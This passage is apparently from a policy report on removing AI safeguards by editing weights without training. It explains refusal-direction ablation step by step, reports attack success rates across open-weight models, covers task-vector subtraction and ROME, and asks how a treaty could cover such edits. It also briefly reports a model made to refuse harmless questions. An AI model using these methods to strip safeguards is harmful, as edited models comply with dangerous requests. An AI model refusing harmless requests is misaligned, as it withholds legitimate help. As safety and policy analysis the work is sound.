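# Removing AI Safeguards by Editing Weights Without Training, and How a Treaty Could Cover It

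## Open-weight models, refusal training and rules on training runs

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Anyone who has the weights can remove these refusals by editing them. The best-known edit is refusal-direction ablation, or "abliteration". Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe it as a single closed-form edit, meaning that a formula gives the new weights directly, without a training run.

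Most proposals for international agreements on AI focus on training, because that is when a model acquires its abilities. People also change weights in many ordinary ways without training, for instance to make a model small enough for a laptop, and drafters have good reason to exempt these changes. But a rule that regulated only training would also allow an edit that removes a model's refusals in one calculation.

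### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection strength is a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. The activations, which are the numbers the network computes from a particular input to produce its answer, vary from prompt to prompt and are gone once the computation is over. A change to the weights affects every later conversation.

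Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token has its own vector (a list of numbers) that the layers update in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token separately. Both read from the stream and add their result back to it. If $x_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

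$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell).$$

In these equations, the layers only add to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) restates this by describing the stream at any depth as the vector for the original token plus everything the layers have written so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Information that one layer writes in some direction of that space stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it.

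A component's output also passes through a matrix of weights just before it joins the stream. Direct edits to a model's behaviour work by changing this matrix, which changes what the component can add to the stream.

### Gradient descent and refusal training

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A developer starts with random values and improves them by gradient descent. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number. The gradient of the loss says, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

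$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then it repeats the procedure on the next batch, a great many times over. Most rules about "training" have this loop in mind.

The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Given a dangerous question, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely.

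Refusal comes from post-training, the shorter stage that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue gradient descent on example conversations, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards those that match human preferences. For example, it rewards the model for refusing to explain nerve-agent synthesis and for giving a helpful answer about pesticide safety. Over many rounds, the model learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

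Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge and does little to delete it, as shown by how easily the refusals can be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the main experiments. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another team needed roughly a hundred examples to undo safety training, and a third found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened a model's refusals. A hundred examples could hardly have taught a model everything it then explained, so the knowledge must already have been there.

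All of these attacks use gradient descent, though, so they count as training even if a rule on training exempts runs that small. Refusal-direction ablation achieves a similar result without a loss function or repeated updates.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The owner of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets users send requests, so the model's trained refusals are only one layer of protection. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the leading closed developers usually combine training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of acceptable-use rules. Brugere and colleagues also list rate limits and revocable access. If a user finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals, a filter may still catch the answer, and the company can close the account and fix the flaw for everyone at once.

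A user can run an open-weight model with no filter and no log. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the one in the weights, which the user is free to rewrite. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that after release a developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect abuse or trace an incident to its source. It adds that one person's modification can serve many others, because anyone who removes a model's safeguards can upload the altered copy.

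Release is also irreversible. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual misusers. But copies remain on private disks, and developers cannot make the owners of those copies install a safer version.

The contrast between open and closed models has exceptions. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface, and *MAIAM* cites a team that removed a closed model's protections this way. Thieves could also steal closed weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The largest open-weight models require expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This barrier is probably temporary. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks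 AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

There are still strong reasons to publish weights. Researchers can inspect the model, a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and speakers of minority languages can adapt a system that no company would adapt for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction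 matters little here, since an edit needs only the weights.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

The best open-weight models are only months behind proprietary ones, so removing their refusals is more than a minor worry. For the best open-weight models on December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. That was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the open-weight leader, and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. So anyone can now download and edit a model about as capable as the best that companies were selling at the start of September.

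Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. In cybersecurity, where refusals matter a good deal, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a lag of 6 to 7 months. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests that public benchmarks slightly understate the lag. All these comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

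Even if the longest of these estimates is right, open-weight models have abilities worth safeguarding. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why proposed agreements count training operations

Regulators need a way to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has built them, and they usually use the amount of arithmetic done in training. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number it performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight per token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. A model with ten billion weights that learns from a trillion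 tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Epoch AI lists $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, and a speculative $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold on training compute, ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, and regulate the models above it. Capability tends to rise with training compute, and risk can rise with capability, so the threshold works as a first filter for models that need closer examination. Compute is also practical to monitor, because large runs need many advanced chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the quality of a dataset or an algorithm.

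The measure has known weaknesses. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Experts also disagree about whether to count post-training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a pre-training run "sometimes a proxy for risk" and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training or the use of models as well. That advice looks sound, since Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from those later stages. But it still concerns abilities that a model gains, and a FLOP count does not show when a model loses a safeguard without gaining an ability.

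### Quantization, pruning and merging

A rule on training must define training, and the simplest broad definition, any change to a model's weights, would cover much routine work.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which can let its owner run it on a good desktop computer instead of a server. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output, again to save memory and time. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights.

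Hobbyists and companies constantly quantize and prune models, often in minutes or hours on a single machine. These changes usually make a model slightly worse because they discard information. Requiring a licence for them would burden a very large number of harmless users, and inspectors would have little hope of enforcing it. This makes it appealing to include a non-learning exemption, a clause that frees such weight changes from the rules on training.

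The case for exemption is weaker for merging, since people often merge models to combine their skills. The boundary with learning is also not perfectly clean, because some versions of quantization and pruning include a round of gradient descent to restore lost performance. Still, the exemption is reasonable as a rough rule. It rests on the assumptions that a model becomes more dangerous by gaining capabilities and that it gains them by learning.

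Removing refusals contradicts the first half of that idea. The edit adds no knowledge to the model and may even make it slightly worse at ordinary tasks, but the model will now comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. The edit resembles quantization in its method and the computing it needs, but its consequences resemble those of malicious fine-tuning, which at least counts as training under a rule on training runs. Should an agreement that exempts weight changes made without learning still cover those that remove safeguards? If so, should it identify them by their method, the computing they need, their effect on the model, or their purpose?

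## How a refusal direction is found and removed from the weights

Refusal-direction ablation came out of interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Researchers in that field commonly hypothesize that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal in each of the 13 chat models they examined, then removed it with a small change to the weights. Later researchers have disputed how much of refusal a single direction captures, but most of them start from the paper's calculation of the direction.

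### Computing the direction

The method compares two averages. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream after the model had read the whole request but before it began its reply. If $x(h_i)$ is the recorded vector for the $i$-th harmful instruction and $x(b_j)$ the vector for the $j$-th harmless one, the two averages and the refusal direction are

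$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x(h_i), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x(b_j), \qquad r = \frac{\mu-\nu}{\lVert \mu-\nu\rVert}.$$

Dividing the difference by its length $\lVert \mu-\nu\rVert$ gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording, so the direction mostly reflects what the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack.

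Each layer yields its own vector, so the team had many candidates per model. They tested these on a small, separate set of instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. This took about an hour for the largest models. The procedure needs examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers, and it computes no gradients. However, a treaty's drafters would have to decide whether averaging over data counts as a kind of learning.

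For example, suppose the stream has only two dimensions, and its activations average (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Dividing the difference by its length gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

### Removing it from an activation

Any vector $x$ splits into a part along $r$ and a part at right angles to it. The dot product $r\cdot x$ measures the first part, and ablation subtracts it:

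$$x' = x - r\,(r\cdot x) = (I - rr^{\mathsf T})\,x.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $rr^{\mathsf T}$ projects a vector onto $r$. For example, if $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, their dot product is $0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2$. Subtracting $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $r$ is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so it has no component along $r$.

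The same step sends both averages, (4, 5) and (1, 1), to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). This would happen with any numbers, because the averages differ only along $r$. Harmful and harmless requests now have the same average, although individual requests still differ in every other direction. The projection also changes the harmless average, which had a component of 1.4 along $r$. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a comparison of older and newer releases of open-weight models, mentions this offset as a flaw of the original technique that later variants try to correct.

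### Moving the edit into the weights

So far, ablation is something a program does while the model runs, at every layer and for every token. Arditi and colleagues showed that a change to the weights has the same effect. If $W$ is a component's final matrix and $t$ the vector that enters it, the component adds $Wt$ to the stream, and $Wt$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$. Once $r$ is gone from every column, no weighted sum of them can contain it. The edit is therefore the earlier projection, applied to each column:

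$$W' = (I - rr^{\mathsf T})\,W = W - r\,(r^{\mathsf T}W).$$

For a small example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is again the vector (2, 1), which becomes (0.8, −0.6). The second column, (1, 3), has a dot product of 3 with $r$, and subtracting $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$ leaves (−0.8, 0.6). For the input $t = (3, 1)$, the original matrix adds (7, 6) to the stream, which ablation would turn into (1.6, −1.2). The edited matrix adds (1.6, −1.2) directly.

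The difference between the two matrices is

$$W - W' = r\,(r^{\mathsf T}W) = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.8\\1.6&2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every column of this difference is a multiple of $r$. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that one column and one row are enough to describe it. In a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the edit may alter nearly all of the 25 million entries, yet 10,000 numbers specify the whole change. The edit looks drastic in the two-dimensional example because only one other direction is left, but a real stream has hundreds or thousands of others.

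To see why editing every matrix that writes to the stream matches ablation at run time, follow one token through the model. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents it on entry. The edit covers the embedding matrix as well, so this first vector has no component along $r$. Suppose that this is still true when the stream, now $x$, reaches some later component, so that $r\cdot x = 0$. The component adds $Wt$. Ablating the sum gives

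$$(I - rr^{\mathsf T})(x + Wt) = x - r\,(r\cdot x) + W't = x + W't,$$

which is exactly what the edited matrix produces with no ablation at all. The new stream has no component along $r$ either, so the same argument applies to the next component and on through the last layer. Rounding aside, both versions of the model compute the same activations and give the same answers.

The argument holds only if the edit covers every matrix and constant term that adds to the stream. Otherwise, $r$ can get back in. Some architectures also rescale a component's output after the matrix and before it joins the stream, and Young notes that part of an ablated direction then still reaches the stream. This can happen when the rescaling multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which changes the vector's direction. For example, if $r$ is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along $r$,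 but doubling its second coordinate gives (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with $r$ is −0.48. In such models, a run-time experiment only approximates the effect of the weight edit.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories that include fraud, malware and physical harm. They scored each answer twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and once with a classifier that labeled it safe or unsafe. The unedited models refused nearly every instruction. Ablation reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers in all five families. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the classifier labeled safe fell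 from 97% to 15%.

The 1% and 15% figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. An edited Gemma 7B output what amounts to a recipe for bath salts when prompted for a bomb-making tutorial. An edited Llama 3 70B output an explanation that the Earth is round when prompted to prove that it is flat.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. This removed slightly more of the model's safeguards than the weight edit did, leaving no refusals and 8% of answers safe. But someone first had to assemble the harmful answers, while the weight edit needed none and cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights.

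The researchers also tested the reverse by adding the difference $\mu - \nu$ to the stream while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those as well. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. This test matters because removing a direction might stop refusals merely by disrupting the model. Since removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal, the direction is very likely part of the cause. In a smaller experiment that supports this conclusion, a string of apparent gibberish that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing also strongly suppressed the direction, though the team studied only one such string in one model.

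The edit does not work just by blocking certain phrases, since an edited Llama 3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat it. The model also still named the harmful requests when asked which of five it would reject, though its reasons were muddled. That is a single example, but it suggests that asking a model about its own rules is a poor way to tell whether someone has edited it.

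The results varied more between models when the team tested them on HarmBench, a different set of 159 harmful requests, using each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Harmful requests succeeded 78% to 84% of the time with the edited Qwen models but only 4% to 23% with the edited Llama 2 models. Without the system prompt, the Llama 2 figures rose to between 61% and 80%. The Llama 2 prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but these do not fully explain the gap, since giving the same text to the edited Qwen models barely reduced the harmful requests' success rate. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its system prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones here.

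The edit left general ability almost intact. The table gives benchmark scores before and after the edit for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell the most.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
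| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Most changes in the first two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is TruthfulQA, where scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Later studies have looked for side effects that these benchmarks would miss.

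Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which have had no refusal training. The direction was already active in the base models, strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. Refusal training therefore seems to attach a new behaviour to a distinction that the model had already learned from text. The name "refusal direction" may also be imprecise, since Arditi and colleagues concede that the vector might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger".

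### Whether refusal is a single direction

The title of the 2024 paper suggests two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that refusal occupies a single dimension inside the model, and the second is that deleting a single direction is enough to stop the model from refusing. Later experiments have cast considerable doubt on the first claim but much less on the second.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the refusal direction $r$ by gradient descent instead of averaging. They kept the model's weights frozen and adjusted $r$ until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the resulting directions was about as effective as removing the mean difference and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on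 average.

The team then searched for whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. An $N$-dimensional cone consists of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. A one-dimensional account of refusal cannot accommodate this. But the test consisted of sampling 256 directions from each cone and ablating them one at a time. It shows that many different single deletions work, which is no reason to think that an editor must make several at once. A chain has many links, and cutting any one of them is enough.

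Another of their experiments does favour removing several directions. Directions at right angles can still interact because the layers between them are not linear, and the team saw that ablating one direction weakened another later in the model. They therefore looked for directions that did not affect each other's strength at any layer. They found several, and removing any one of them suppressed some refusals. When they removed these directions together from Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each added direction, and with four it exceeded the rate from removing the mean difference. This is fair evidence for separate mechanisms, but it comes from one small model.

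*SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantage for removing multiple directions. It replaced the single harmful average with a set of points spread across the harmful activations, using a clustering method called a self-organising map. Subtracting the harmless average from each point gave a pool of closely related directions, and an automated search picked the best two to seven to remove together. On HarmBench, this had a higher success rate than removing the single mean-difference direction on all eight models tested. Success rose from 15% to 88% on Llama 3 8B and from 39% to 96% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 81% to 88% on Qwen 7B.

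These figures probably overstate the value of extra directions. The search tried hundreds of combinations and kept whichever produced the most harmful answers on a validation set, so the comparison mixes the effect of using more directions with the effect of searching harder for good ones. On Gemma 2 9B, a single direction learned with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues reached 92%, which suggests that most of the gain there came from a better direction. The same method reached only 32% on Llama 3 8B, so the extra directions may matter more in that model. Piras and colleagues, who kept the default system prompts on, measured 0% for the mean difference on Llama 2 7B and say they could not reproduce the 22.6% that the 2024 team had reported.

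Models also refuse for reasons other than danger, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused almost everything. The style of refusal varied, with one direction producing moral objections and another producing short expressions of confusion.

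Removal was less uniform. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on a common pool of prompts that the models had refused. In 27 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, removing the direction eliminated fewer than a quarter of the refusals. But a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated between 69.5% and 87.1% of them, so one direction works well when the prompts used to compute it are varied enough. The low figures for individual categories call for some caution, because in another of the paper's tests, removing a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left 30% to 50% of the other kinds in place. The two results are hard to reconcile, though both fit the team's proposed explanation that all refusals share a core of features and also involve many features specific to a subject or style.

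### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. The mean difference cannot separate recognising harm from refusing, because it compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

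To check that the difference was causal, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests about whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. *HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, confirms that the two directions diverge in certain layers and reports the same structure in five model families.

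So a model without its refusal direction probably still represents harmful requests as harmful but answers them anyway. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern after malicious fine-tuning, which reversed the refusals but barely changed the internal signal of harmfulness. They did not test the weight edit, so its effect on that signal is inferred.

The evidence as a whole favours an account in which refusal involves several related directions with a common core, and harm is represented separately. As Young concludes in reviewing the same dispute, this does not establish that an editor has to remove multiple directions. Whether that is necessary seems to vary from model to model. Young tested five pairs of older and newer releases with 972 harmful prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair refused between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more than its predecessor.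 Newer models thus differ in how well they resist the edit, even leaving aside defences designed to defeat it.

### Reasoning models

The 2024 results all concern chat models that answer immediately, which have to settle whether to refuse before they produce their first word. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, a long passage of working, and the outcome could change anywhere along it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five final answers for each chain. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the prompt alone does not settle the outcome.

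For prompts where the chain of thought made the difference, how early the outcome became fixed depended on the model. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

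Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each model and removed it at run time. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four. Before ablation, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that a request about setting up a drug laboratory broke its policy, and refused. Afterwards it reasoned that the user might be a legitimate researcher, and complied. But the method was less reliable than on ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%, far more than most of the losses in the 2024 table. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model uses much of the same internal computation for safety questions as for other problems, so one direction no longer separates them cleanly. Three of the four models had learned by imitation and all were small, so the losses may differ in the large reasoning models that now lead the open-weight rankings.

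## Task vectors and other weight edits that need no training

Before refusal-direction ablation, researchers had other ways to change a model's behaviour by calculation. By the end of 2022, they were adding and subtracting whole sets of weights and using a formula to rewrite single facts. These edits can also weaken safeguards, and routine compression sometimes does so by accident. Several of these methods need no new training but depend on training that someone has already done.

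### Adding and subtracting weights

Fine-tuning moves a model from one set of weights to another. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference a task vector and use it as an edit in its own right:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for the same weights afterwards, and $\theta$ for the model the editor wants to change, which must have the same architecture. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. A positive $\lambda$ adds what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative one subtracts it.

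To make GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic, the team first fine-tuned a copy of it on online comments with high toxicity scores. This raised the share of the copy's outputs that a classifier labelled toxic from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and its share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size.

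Subtraction also did better than two alternatives. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Running gradient descent in reverse on the toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs but ruined the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting task vectors also worked on an image model, cutting its average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% while its accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

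The formula works the same way for caution as for toxicity. Suppose a model has just two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) before safety training and (1.5, 1.0) after it. The task vector is (0.5, −1.0). Subtracting it from the tuned model gives

$$(1.5,\ 1.0) - (0.5,\ -1.0) = (1.0,\ 2.0),$$

which is the base model exactly. At half strength, the result is (1.25, 1.5), midway between the two. Negating a safety vector at full strength therefore undoes the safety training completely, and this follows from the definition without any experiment.

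In this simple form, though, the edit gives nobody anything new, because anyone who can calculate the difference already has the base model. Developers also tend to teach helpfulness and refusal together, so subtracting all the weight changes from post-training removes much of the model's ability to follow instructions along with its refusals.

Task vectors become more useful when people apply them to other models. Suppose someone has fine-tuned the safe model for mathematics, moving its weights to (1.8, 1.1). Subtracting the same safety vector gives (1.3, 2.1), which is the base model plus the mathematics shift of (0.3, 0.1). The arithmetic is exact, but the resulting model may not behave like the base model with added mathematical skill, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adding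 task vectors relies on different tasks occupying nearly perpendicular parts of weight space, so that they do not interfere. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors in image models are usually close to perpendicular, except when the tasks resemble each other.

### Restoring safety with the same arithmetic

Adding a safety vector can restore refusals that ordinary fine-tuning has weakened. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on five harmless datasets: three of general instructions in different languages, one of code and one of mathematics. They then added a safety vector to each resulting model. When fine-tuning had adjusted only a small set of extra weights, the share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% on average. When it had adjusted every weight, the share fell from 9.2% to 1.5%, about the level of the original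 chat model. Task performance fell by an average of 2.4% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

To get this vector, the team fine-tuned the chat model to answer 100 harmful questions, then subtracted the damaged model's weights from the original's. Subtracting the base model from the chat model would have mixed safety with helpfulness. The repair therefore depended on someone first training the safeguards out, and subtracting the vector from the original chat model would only reproduce the damaged copy the team already had.

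Later methods refine the repair. *LSSF* (2026) adds only a low-rank part of the safety vector, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safe one. *LSSF* also points out that aligning a model is much harder than compromising it, which matters for policy.

One safety vector may not suit every model. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trained pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights) for eight subject areas, one of each pair with added safety data and one without. It subtracted the unsafe adapter from the safe one in each pair, and the resulting differences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.028 across areas, which is almost a right angle. The 2024 result, in which a single vector helped after five different kinds of fine-tuning, may still be compatible with this, because many different weight changes can produce similar behaviour. The 2026 study also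 found that safety training affects activations in similar ways across areas. A borrowed vector may therefore work even if retraining would have produced a very different one, but this isn't guaranteed.

A firmer limit is that the usual operations make sense only when every task vector starts from the same pre-trained weights, as *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) explains. A vector from a Llama model is therefore of no use for editing a Qwen model. However, the study found that when different image-and-text models learned the same task, their outputs shifted in similar ways, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.47, against 0.23 for one model learning different tasks. This similarity could eventually make it possible to transfer a task from one family of models to another, but not by adding weights directly.

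Subtraction may also be more reliable than addition. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of models that control robots, subtracting a task's vector reduced success on that task to 0% and left success on control tasks at 100%. A random edit of the same size reduced success on the target task by only about a quarter. Adding vectors gave erratic results. The average of two task vectors worked well on one starting model, but on another it left the robot unable to do either the target or the control tasks. Robot control differs greatly from refusal, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the asymmetry that *LSSF* describes.

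### Rewriting facts with ROME and MEMIT

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model, for instance to correct one that has gone out of date. The method known as ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats the last matrix of one MLP as a lookup table. An input vector, the key, represents a subject such as the Space Needle, and the matrix turns it into an output vector, the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a matrix $\hat W$ that maps the key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ and otherwise changes as little as possible:

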